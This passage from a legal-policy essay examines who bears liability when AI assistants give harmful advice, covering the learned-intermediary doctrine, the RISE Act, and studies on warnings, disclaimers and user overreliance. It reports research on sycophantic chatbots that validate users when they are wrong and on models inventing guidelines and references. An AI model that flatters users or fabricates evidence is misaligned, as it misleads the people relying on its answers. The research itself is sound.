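Some arrangements fit neither description, such as a Utah pilot scheme that allows the company Doctronic to use AI to renew certain prescriptions. Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025) raises the possibility that an AI system that replaces a doctor could count as the learned intermediary, so that a drug company would meet its duty by supplying warnings to the AI. The law firm points out that such a system may know more about medicines than the patient does. But the doctrine requires more than expertise. The patient gives up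 a direct warning from the manufacturer in exchange for a doctor who owes her a duty and whom she can sue. An AI system cannot be sued, and vendors disclaim a doctor's responsibilities in their terms. If a court accepted the idea without making the vendor answerable, the patient could have neither a direct warning nor an intermediary she could sue.

### Can a doctor vouch for reasoning she cannot inspect?

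Even when a doctor makes the decision, some scholars doubt that she can act as an intermediary for a system whose workings are hidden from her. Tschider (2025), in *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries*, warns that injured patients will be more likely to go uncompensated if courts put too much faith in federal device regulation and doctors' expertise. Duffourc and Gerke (2024), in *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era*, argue that people who cannot tell how an AI reached a recommendation may find it difficult or impossible to spot its errors.

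Xu goes further and calls the doctrine a "categorical mismatch" for generative AI. The doctrine assumes that the doctor is well placed to judge what a risk means for her patient. But Xu argues that a busy clinician is worse placed than the developer to detect when a model has invented evidence for its advice. Federal guidance exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device if, among other things, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Xu thinks language models fail that test. A model's explanation of its answer is more output and may not reflect how it produced the answer. The references it cites may not exist or may not support the claim. It also often presents a single confident recommendation without showing how uncertain the result was.

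Doctors rely on testing to learn how often a drug helps, how often it harms, and which patients are most at risk. They have never needed to inspect a drug's chemistry to prescribe it, and they have safely used some drugs for decades before anyone understood how they worked. A doctor could use an AI system in the same way if its vendor published reliable error rates for the task at hand.

This is a good answer to the claim that a doctor must understand the system's reasoning, but it requires test results that are often harder to obtain for an assistant than for a drug. Manufacturers test a drug for particular conditions and doses, and the tablets stay the same. A doctor can infer little about an assistant's error rate on rashes from its error rate on drug interactions, and a new version of the model may change both. A vendor that wants to be treated like a drug company would have to keep testing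 the assistant on each task and tell doctors the results.

Doctors can also check many answers without knowing how the AI produced them. Xu imagines a hospital's language model that recommends 5 mg of the blood thinner apixaban twice a day for an 82-year-old who weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.7 mg/dL, a sign of weak kidneys. The model cites a made-up guideline, the doctor approves the dose because time is short, and the patient has a severe bleed. The drug's prescribing information halves the dose for patients who meet at least two of three criteria: being at least 80, weighing 60 kg or less, and having a creatinine level of at least 1.5 mg/dL. This patient meets all three, so the doctor could have caught the mistake by reading the prescribing information. The scenario is therefore better evidence about time pressure than about hidden reasoning. Hidden reasoning would matter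 more if the model had proposed a diagnosis after reading hundreds of pages of records, because the doctor would have no similar reference to check.

Another of Xu's invented cases is closer to *Reyes*. A clinic uses a chatbot to assess patients' risk of suicide. Clinicians are supposed to supervise it, but the clinic sends them only the results above a set risk level, and they have accepted 99% of its "low-risk" results over the past year. A patient it rated low-risk then dies by suicide. The high acceptance rate alone proves little, since the results might have been right. But if no clinician looked at this patient's result, nobody exercised the judgment the doctrine depends on. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, similarly argue that meaningful oversight requires competence and independence as well as a human formally in the loop.

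Xu proposes that developers should bear more liability as their systems operate with less meaningful human review. Courts could partly achieve this through section 6(d). A vendor has a reasonable claim to the doctrine's protection if it tells clinicians how its system fails and sells it for use where they have time to consider each case, but its claim is weak if it knows that a clinic will use the system to process patients faster than anyone can review their cases.

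### The RISE Act

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a bill that would write a similar division of responsibility into federal law. The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, would protect AI developers from civil liability for errors when a "learned professional" uses their product to serve a client. It defines learned professionals as licensed or certified people who owe clients a duty of care and exercise independent judgment when they use tools such as AI. Lummis gives doctors, lawyers, engineers and financial advisers as examples.

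A developer would have to meet several conditions:

- Before release, it must publish a model card, a technical document that covers the product's training data, test results, intended uses and limitations.
- It must also publish the model specification, meaning the instructions that shape the product's behaviour. This includes the system prompt, the text that a model receives before the user's question.
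- It may black out only trade secrets that have nothing to do with safety, and must justify each deletion in writing.
- It must give professionals clear and conspicuous documentation of the product's known limitations, the ways it fails and the uses it is suited to.
- It must update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a significant new type of failure. If it misses the deadline, it loses its immunity for later harm that the delay causes.

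The immunity would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation. It would override state law only for professional use, so it would not affect Marta's claim.

The bill is considerably more generous to companies than the doctrine it resembles.

| | Learned-intermediary doctrine | RISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Claims it can defeat | Failure to warn the patient | Most civil claims over an AI error, including claims about design |
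| Experts | Mainly prescribing doctors | Licensed professionals in any field |
| What the company must provide | An adequate warning to the expert | Specified public documents, and documentation for professionals |

Supporters see this as a fair exchange. The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis argues that current law exposes developers to lawsuits even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly (*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). Professionals would get better information and remain responsible for their advice.

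The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, advised Lummis's office on the draft and tentatively endorsed it. Its policy lead, Daniel Kokotajlo, had reservations, which VentureBeat reported in *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). He worried that a company could keep its specification secret by accepting liability, and might do so where the risks were greatest. He also thought that thirty days could be too long to wait for disclosure in a crisis, and that companies might black out too much. The bill partly addresses the last concern by requiring companies to justify what they black out, but it does not appoint anyone to check the justifications.

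Suppose a financial adviser uses an AI product that miscalculates a tax bill in a way a competent adviser could miss, and the client loses $100,000. The adviser has not been negligent, and the developer is immune because it published the right documents. The client would probably recover nothing, even if the developer could have fixed the fault cheaply. Under the learned-intermediary doctrine, a patient in a similar position could at least try to prove that the product's design was defective.

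The RISE Act has made no visible progress. The American Institute of Physics' tracker, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, lists no co-sponsors and no action since the bill's introduction, and PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* still listed it in the Senate Commerce Committee in July 2026. The planned start date of 1 December 2025 has passed, and the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. By contrast, Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the CLAIM Act, proposed by Democratic Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

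### When no expert is involved

Marta asked the assistant on her own, so its vendor cannot claim that it warned an expert on her behalf. Her doctor was the intermediary for the maker of her blood-pressure tablets, but had no part in her conversation with the assistant and received no warning from the assistant's vendor.

The vendor might reply that its guidance told Marta to consult a professional. A court should judge that advice as a warning to her. It did not put a professional between her and the vendor, just as Wyeth's leaflet did not put a doctor in the Texas clinic. The vendor also cannot assume that a doctor will learn about the conversation and correct the answer in time. Etkin and Joralemon want clinicians to routinely ask patients whether they have used a chatbot for advice about medicines or symptoms, but they cite a survey of nearly 1,700 American doctors in which 29% said no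 patient had ever told them about using AI.

Without this defence, the vendor could still argue that an answer is not a product, or that a better warning would have changed nothing. But if it owes a warning, Marta herself must be able to understand it. A note that decongestants "may potentiate hypertension" might be enough for a pharmacist, but Marta would need to read that the remedy could raise her blood pressure to a dangerous level. A system card that describes how often the model overlooks drug interactions would not help her, just as Wyeth's leaflet did not help Anita's mother, who never saw it.

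## Do warnings change what users of AI assistants do?

Researchers who study product warnings usually describe understanding as one step in a chain, in which people notice a warning, understand it, believe that it applies to them, and then act. Marta would have had to see the line under the chat box, realise that a "mistake" could be a dangerous answer about a cold remedy, suspect that she had just received one, and open the leaflet.

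People can drop out at each of the four steps, so even a fairly good warning loses many of them. If four in five users got past each step, only about 41% would act on the warning. Still, in trials, health warnings on food and alcohol have made people less likely to choose the labelled products. Those labels show shoppers which product to avoid, but users who see a general notice on an assistant must still work out which answers to doubt.

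### Who reads the terms?

Few people open the terms of an online service. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

Having only one or two careful readers in a thousand undermines a common argument for leaving such terms alone, which is that a careful minority will shop elsewhere and so force companies to treat everyone fairly. Bakos and colleagues also concluded that the main obstacle was reading and understanding the document, not getting to it, so a more prominent link would probably help little.

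People who have the terms in front of them don't spend long on them either. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) asked 543 people to join a made-up social network called NameDrop. Its terms of service would have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read at a normal speed, but participants spent 51 seconds on them on average, and 93% accepted. Almost all (98%) missed clauses about sharing their data with employers and the US National Security Agency and handing over a first-born child as payment. Those who refused the terms had spent 90 seconds longer on them.

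Neither study involved an AI assistant, and both concern documents that people encounter before they start, not a notice they can see while they work. But they are good evidence that a vendor can't assume a user knew something just because it was in the terms. Judging by these figures, hardly any Claude users will have read the warning in Anthropic's terms that detail can make a wrong answer look accurate.

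### Testing the standard notice

Users are more likely to see a general notice, such as ChatGPT's "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Two research teams have tested this wording, and neither found that it made people less likely to accept what ChatGPT had written.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. The students chose one, read feedback attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other, and could then change their answer. A randomly chosen group saw a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students in that group changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for the rest.

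The paper's title overstates its result, because the students gave ChatGPT's advice little weight to begin with. Researchers measure that weight by how far a person moves from her first answer towards the adviser's, on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (full adoption). The students averaged 0.15, compared with 0.30 in earlier research on advice-taking. Even without a warning, they rejected ChatGPT's suggestion about 85% of the time, so a warning could do little to make them more cautious. Kıyak and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves.

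The estimate is also imprecise. The odds of switching were 1.09 times as high with the notice as without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.46 to 2.59, so the data are compatible with the notice more than halving the odds or more than doubling them.

The result is also hard to apply to Marta because the researchers deliberately made the cases ambiguous, so a student who switched had not made a mistake. The experiment tested whether the notice made students less willing to take advice, not whether it helped them reject bad advice. Unlike Marta, the students also had some training and an opinion of their own to defend.

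The notice may have had one effect. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who had seen the notice explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who had not. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). If the difference is real, the notice made some students think harder about a decision they would have made anyway.

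Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tried the same notice on the general public in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. In their first experiment, most of the 603 American adults read a one-sided article that the researchers had produced with ChatGPT. It defended trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. A control group read about a retired radio host. People who read the economics article agreed more than the control group with claims supporting the theory, whether the article was attributed to ChatGPT or to a human author.

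Adding the notice after the article did not significantly reduce that agreement or people's trust in AI-generated information. A further statistical test gave moderate support for the notice having no effect on agreement, but only weak support for it having no effect on trust.

The experiment was a hard test for a notice that tells people to check. Participants read the article, did a one-minute word puzzle and then answered the questions, with no step for checking anything. They also gave opinions on economic policy, where people can agree with an article's conclusion for their own reasons.

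### Less trust, same decision

A longer explanation can change what people think of AI without changing what they do with its answers. In the same experiment, another group first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems can repeat human biases and produce false claims. They trusted AI-generated information less, but the article influenced their views about as much as it did without the passage. Spearing and colleagues suggest that these readers distrusted the source but didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with its arguments. Similarly, Marta could be very suspicious of AI and still not know that a decongestant can raise her blood pressure.

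Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, report a similar gap for sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. In their experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

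Three of the four groups had a banner above the chat throughout. One banner said only that the chatbot was an AI and not a human, and had no detectable effect. Another added a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The most detailed banner also mentioned harm to people's relationships and well-being. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the two banners with warnings changed people's answers compared with no banner.

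| What people reported | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they had been in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Intention to repair the relationship | +0.06 | −0.01 |

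The changes were statistically significant in the first four rows but not in the last two. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the labels changed perceptions but did not reliably reduce the chatbot's influence. They suggest that flattery may influence people by making them feel understood, a feeling the labels left intact, or that people assume such warnings apply to others.

The results support a more cautious version of that conclusion. All the effects were small, and people's belief that they had been right fell almost as much as their rating of the chatbot's objectivity. The researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect that would interest them, and the results don't rule out a slightly larger effect on people's belief that they were right. The finding on repairing the relationship is firmer for the most detailed banner, where the confidence interval excludes an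 improvement of 0.15.

Every group also talked to a sycophantic chatbot, so this experiment can't show how much influence a label could have removed. The researchers relied on earlier studies for the claim that such chatbots make people less willing to make up after a conflict.

The banners were also incomplete by the standards courts apply to product warnings. They described a fault but not how to avoid its effects, for example by asking the chatbot to argue the other person's side. And they stayed the same throughout the conversation instead of appearing beside specific flattering replies.

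A disclaimer might even raise trust. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), an exploratory survey of 52 people, found that some took AI disclaimers as a sign of honesty. The idea needs a much larger test before anyone relies on it.

### A disclaimer that helped with one task

A plain disclaimer improved people's judgment in part of an experiment reported in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). The researchers gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and asked them to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. On the logic questions, the researchers made the advice equally likely to be correct or incorrect.

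One group saw ordinary advice. The others saw one of three variations:

- a disclaimer after the advice, beginning "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem"
- red and pink highlighting on the words to which the model had given a low probability
- an argument for an answer that left the reader to work out which answer it supported

For the logic questions, when a person's first answer differed from the advice, the researchers recorded whether the person switched to the advised answer. They then divided the rate at which people followed good advice by the rate for bad advice. A ratio of 1 means that people cannot tell good advice from bad.

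| Version of the advice | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

All three variations reduced the share of bad advice that people followed. People also followed less of the good advice when they saw highlighting or had to work out the answer, but those drops could have been due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of good to bad advice followed. It was also the only version in which people who followed bad advice gained significantly less confidence than people who followed good advice.

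In this experiment, people who saw the disclaimer behaved differently on the logic questions. Blanchard and colleagues understate that result in their review, where they cite the experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour.

Still, the result is weak evidence on its own. It did not recur with the jars, where the disclaimer made people move less towards the advice but did not make them significantly better at telling good advice from bad. Bo and colleagues compared the ratio with that for ordinary advice twelve times, counting three definitions of reliance for the jars. Only this comparison was statistically significant (p = 0.04), and one such result in twelve could easily be luck.

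The disclaimer did not significantly improve people's final answers either. Across all the groups, participants got 36% of the logic questions right on their own and 46% after seeing the advice. They would have got 62% right if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice. Participants who saw the disclaimer still followed 44% of the bad advice.

The researchers also asked participants not to consult outside sources, so people told to "verify" could do little more than think again. They had less reason to do so than Marta, since they could earn at most 26 cents for correct answers.

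The wording and placement may have helped. Unlike a notice under the chat box, this disclaimer came at the end of each piece of advice and explained that it was worth checking because the model might not know enough about the user's situation. The researchers also mention an earlier classroom study in which disclaimers reduced students' reliance on wrong guidance. But they expect a fixed disclaimer to work best on new or occasional users, because people learn to ignore warnings that usually turn out to be unnecessary. Participants in the experiment saw the disclaimer at most four times.

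### Would a more specific warning work better?

Spearing and colleagues tested a much more specific message in their second experiment, with 620 American adults. The new article contained invented experts and statistics. After reading it, some participants read a 77-word correction, which summarised criticisms of the theory and reported that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading. The correction reduced the article's influence. When people had also read a general passage about AI's faults beforehand, the researchers could no longer detect any influence.

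The correction alone did not do significantly better than the general passage alone, so the experiment doesn't prove that specific messages work better than general ones. A vendor would also struggle to issue such corrections, because it would have to know that the answer was wrong. If it knew that when Marta asked her question, it could give her the right answer instead.

A vendor can more easily warn people about whole subjects. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, tested short lessons on asking ChatGPT health questions. They analyzed results from 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. Some watched an animation, some looked at a set of images, and a control group saw neither.

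Participants then rated, on a five-point scale, how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various health questions. For higher-risk questions, the control group averaged 3.12, the images group 2.69 and the animation group 2.42. The lessons made no difference to lower-risk questions. A general notice ought to have the same effect, making people more cautious only where a mistake could hurt them, but it gives them no help in doing so.

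Ayre and colleagues measured intentions, however, and people are often less careful than they intend to be. Their trial also looked at the decision to ask a question, which comes before any answer. A lesson of this kind might have led Marta to ask a pharmacist at the start, but the trial doesn't show what she would have done after getting a confident reply.

Disclaimers attached to individual health answers are closer to her situation. Denecke and Gabarron (*But it sounded confident*, 2026) showed 115 people fifteen short exchanges with a chatbot about problems such as chest pain, rashes and heartburn. When the reply included a disclaimer, between 50% and almost 90% of participants said they would seek a second opinion, depending on the exchange. Without a disclaimer, the range was 41% to almost 90%.

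These ranges are weak evidence about the effect of the disclaimers, because the replies also differed in subject, accuracy and tone, and the disclaimers were worded differently. The highest figure with a disclaimer was for a reply that told someone to ignore heartburn, claiming it is never dangerous. Three quarters of participants disagreed that this advice was accurate, so many would presumably have wanted a second opinion even without the disclaimer.

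Denecke and Gabarron recommend warnings that match the symptom and tell people what to do, for example, to call emergency services about chest pain. The advice is sensible and close to what courts look for in a product warning, but Denecke and Gabarron did not test it in their study.

In their wider review, Blanchard and colleagues likewise found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects, while more targeted cues about where AI systems tend to fail looked promising. But the evidence against general warnings is weaker than that summary suggests, because only three of the eighteen studies they tabulate tested a general warning (those by Kıyak, Spearing, Bo and their respective colleagues).

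Few studies measure doubt or checking separately from reliance, so when a warning fails, researchers often cannot tell at which step it failed. The medical students may have overlooked the notice, or they may have read it and learned nothing new. A larger notice might help if they overlooked it, but not if it told them nothing new.

### Using this evidence in court

The assumption in comment j that people read and heed warnings now looks weak for the guidance that comes with AI assistants. A vendor that follows this research has reason to expect that hardly anyone will read its terms and that many people will see its notice but not change what they do. Under comment l, that strengthens the case for a safer design where one is practical.

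The evidence can also help a user whom the vendor accuses of carelessness. If people who see a notice behave much like people who don't, Marta's failure to check was at least ordinary. But ordinary conduct can still be careless, just as a court can find a speeding driver negligent even though most drivers sometimes speed.

A vendor might cite the same experiments against the heeding presumption, the legal presumption that a user would have followed an adequate warning. But if it argues that people ignore warnings, it can hardly also tell a jury that its notice kept users safe.

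The evidence also doesn't fully support the argument. The tests of ChatGPT's notice compared it with no notice, while Marta's complaint is that she should have received a specific caveat about decongestants. None of these experiments gave people a warning like that just as they were making a real decision about their own health, so they can't show whether it would have worked.

It is hard to say whether the experiments understate or overstate the effect of warnings. Participants had at most a few cents at stake, and might have taken a warning more seriously if they had been about to take a tablet. But they knew that researchers were studying them, which may have made them more careful than usual. They also saw each warning for only a few minutes, whereas a regular ChatGPT user may have seen its notice hundreds of times.

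Vendors could partly answer this question by showing different warnings to randomly chosen users and recording how many open a linked source or ask a follow-up question. A claimant's lawyers would want to see any such results, especially if a more specific warning had worked and the vendor had kept the general one.

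## How much checking can be asked of a user?

A court may ask whether Marta should have checked the answer, whatever the vendor's notice said. American judges have a well-known way of thinking about how much care is enough, which comes from a case about a barge.

### The Hand formula

On 4 January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, was moored at a Manhattan pier. Two men from a tug adjusted its mooring lines badly, and it drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but it sank because nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, whose job was to look after it, had gone ashore 21 hours before it broke loose.

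In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner should bear part of its own loss. He reasoned that someone who omits a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the injury the accident would cause (L), or B < P × L. Hand was describing the owner's duty to other vessels, but he held that an owner who would be liable to others under this test must also bear a share of its own loss. The formula can therefore apply to Marta, who harmed only herself, as well as to the caterer.

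Hand put no numbers into the formula, and he asked little of the barge owner. He thought somebody should have been aboard during the working hours of daylight, in a crowded wartime harbour, but that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". Anthropic's instruction to confirm every output before relying on it is closer to forbidding the bargee to go ashore. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites research that found claims worth checking in 88% of statements in information-seeking conversations, and a user who checked them all would have little reason to use an assistant.

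The court awarded the barge's owner full damages for the collision, because the tug's men would have ignored any protest from the bargee, but only two thirds of the loss from the sinking, which the bargee could have prevented by calling for help.

### When is a check worth making?

A check on an AI answer may also fail to prevent the harm, so the formula needs one more term. A check is worth making when

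c < p × d × L

Here c is how much money, time and trouble the check takes, p is the chance that the answer contains a harmful error, d is the chance that the check catches it, and L is the loss if the error goes uncaught. The figures in this table are invented to show how the formula works.

| Question | Check | p | d | L | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can I take these two medicines together? | Call a pharmacist | 0.05 | 0.9 | $20,000 | $900 |
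| Can I take these two medicines together? | Reread the answer | 0.05 | 0.1 | $20,000 | $100 |
| How long should I bake this loaf? | Look in a good cookbook | 0.05 | 0.9 | $10 | $0.45 |

If the user's time is worth $30 an hour, a ten-minute call to a pharmacist costs $5 of her time, and she should clearly make it. Looking up the loaf is worthwhile only if it takes less than 54 seconds.

Rereading also passes the test, since it takes almost no effort, but it lowers the expected loss only from $1,000 to $900. Calling a pharmacist afterward is still worth $810 if the call is just as likely to catch the errors that rereading missed. One good check is usually enough. A user who calls first lowers the expected loss to $100, and calling a second pharmacist would then be worth at most $90.

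Users seldom know how likely a harmful error is, but they often don't need to. If an error could lead to a $20,000 loss, a $5 call to check is worth making unless harmful errors are rarer than about one in 3,600. Marta had an even easier check, because the leaflet in her packet contained the warning. Unless she had reason to think the assistant was almost never wrong about medicines, she should have read the leaflet, and a court could fairly reduce her compensation because she didn't.

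The same reasoning can excuse someone for not checking when the check would have been more burdensome. Etkin and Joralemon point out that some patients ask an assistant because they have no access to a doctor or can't afford a specialist. For them, c might be several hundred dollars or a week without treatment. A check can also do harm if a cautious friend talks someone out of a medicine she needed and could safely have taken.

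### The Paxlovid error

ChatGPT's false assurance that Paxlovid does not interact with verapamil shows how much d varies from one check to another. A patient who didn't know how the two drugs work would not have caught the error by rereading the answer. Asking ChatGPT for references would also have been a poor check, because it made them up when the researchers asked for them in the same study. Etkin and Joralemon say that any prescriber would have recognised the danger, which puts d close to 1 for calling a prescriber.

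A value for p is harder to get from such studies. Nearly three quarters of ChatGPT's answers to drug questions in that study were incomplete or wrong, but an incomplete answer may be harmless, and newer models have replaced the one tested. Etkin and Joralemon also cite an evaluation of chatbot answers about the 50 most-prescribed drugs in the United States. Evaluators judged that more than a fifth of the answers they reviewed could cause severe harm or death if followed. But they reviewed a set of risky answers, so the share among all answers must have been lower.

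### Can users spot a wrong answer?

The invented value of 0.1 for rereading is close to a measured one. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an early language model, answer patients' questions from a telemedicine site. Four doctors rated the accuracy of its answers. Then 96 laypeople read a mixture of accurate and inaccurate AI answers and answers from the site's own doctors, without knowing who had written them. They judged 95% of the accurate AI answers, 87% of the inaccurate ones and 81% of the doctors' answers to be valid.

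The participants rejected only 13% of the inaccurate answers. Some of those rejections were probably luck, since they also rejected 5% of the accurate ones. They were not significantly more inclined to look for more information after reading inaccurate answers. In a separate experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and were correct about half the time.

The study is less alarming about people's preference for AI than its title suggests. Participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand, which may explain the lower ratings. The "inaccurate" group also included answers that the doctors had marked as doubtful but not wrong. And the participants were only imagining themselves as patients, so they had less reason to read suspiciously. Still, current models write more fluently than GPT-3 did, and their errors are probably no easier to spot.

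Users can also make an answer worse by leaving out information. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* describes an experiment by Bean and colleagues (2026), in which 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios. The three AI models performed well on their own. But people who used them were no better than a control group at deciding what care to seek, and were worse at identifying relevant conditions. Bean and colleagues found that information was exchanged incompletely and that people had difficulty using the models' suggestions, and they attributed the results to these problems.

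A model's score on a medical test may therefore understate p for a layperson, and asking carefully is itself a precaution. If Marta didn't name the cold remedy, the assistant could not have determined that it contained a decongestant. Adding the name would have taken her a few seconds.

Doctors have the knowledge Marta lacked, but they miss errors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six invented patients in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and conventional references as they wished, and about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six patients.

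Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors who saw recommendations without planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the two groups did equally well on the three patients without planted errors, the bad advice lowered their scores on the others by about 28 points. The training did not fully protect the doctors from bad advice. It may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with.

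If trained doctors miss errors in an AI assistant's answers, a court should hesitate to call a layperson careless for missing one. It has more reason to blame her if she consulted no other person or source, because she could have made a phone call without knowing that the answer was wrong.

Whether people make such checks seems to depend more on the person than on the answer. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. Participants could use the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some people checked every time and others never did, depending largely on how much they already trusted chatbots. A warm conversational style made people more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong.

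People who consulted another AI system gave more accurate answers, whereas searching the web made no detectable difference. This is mildly encouraging for users who follow OpenAI's rule about a "sole source of truth" by asking a second assistant. But the researchers had chosen the chatbot's wrong answers in advance, so other systems were not especially likely to repeat them. Real assistants learn from much of the same text and may make the same mistake about a drug.

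### What makes errors easier to catch?

Vendors can make checks easier and more effective. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested two common features of AI answers, explanations and links to sources. They asked 308 people obscure factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, and showed them an AI's answers, which were right half the time. The table shows how often people's final answers were correct.

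| What came with the AI's answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more willing to accept the answer, right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases. Sources alone worked best when the answer was wrong, but adding explanations could work better for an accurate assistant. If these percentages held for an AI that was right 95% of the time, people would be correct about 77% of the time with explanations and sources together, and 71% with sources alone.

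Of the 308 participants, 189 did not click on a single link, so Moffatt's failure to follow the link in Air Canada's reply was ordinary. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links and ignored them. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Opening a source was still a weak check, because those who did so answered wrongly almost two thirds of the time, even though the linked pages were real and mostly accurate.

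Some of the wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People answered correctly 30.3% of the time when a wrong explanation contained a contradiction like this, and 16.7% of the time when it didn't. About 70% of participants still accepted the contradictory answers, so such an answer may not be comparable to the one-eyed horse in the Restatement, whose defect the buyer should have seen. A judge who has just had the contradiction pointed out may overestimate how visible it was.

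Telling people where a system tends to fail can help if they know what to do about it. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) had 225 people classify hotel reviews, satellite images or birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's suggestions, and some saw both the suggestions and notes on where the AI tended to fail, for example that it confused two kinds of woodpecker 80% of the time.

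On the reviews and the birds, people who had the notes did significantly better than people working alone. On the satellite images they did not, probably because people were already about 90% accurate without help. On the woodpeckers, people who saw only the AI's suggestions did worse than people working alone, and the notes removed that disadvantage, as intended.

The results were more discouraging when participants had to decide whether reviews were genuine or fake. The notes told them that the AI was right about only 20% of reviews with many exclamation marks. Reversing its answer on those reviews would have made them right 80% of the time, yet they did no better on them than people without the notes. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people didn't know whether to override the AI. Each group had only about 25 people, and nobody was using a chatbot.

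A note that an assistant often overlooks interactions with blood-pressure drugs would be more like the one about woodpeckers, provided it also included advice to ask a pharmacist. Marta would then raise her estimate of p for her question and know of a check with a high d.

A vendor might also detect overreliance from how people work with an assistant. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip with an assistant that gave them planted misinformation. People who caught more of it tended to read the task carefully first and to edit what they pasted. People who caught less copied whole passages and kept returning to the assistant. Some of them hesitated and asked a follow-up question of the same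 assistant that had misinformed them, then accepted the false information anyway.

These are correlations among mostly young participants from two universities. If they hold more widely, a vendor could prompt only those users who are about to use an answer they haven't read, such as a tenant pasting one into a letter to her landlord. The vendor would have to monitor users closely to do this, and its records could later become evidence of how carefully a user who brings a claim had read the answer.

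### How often do models guess?

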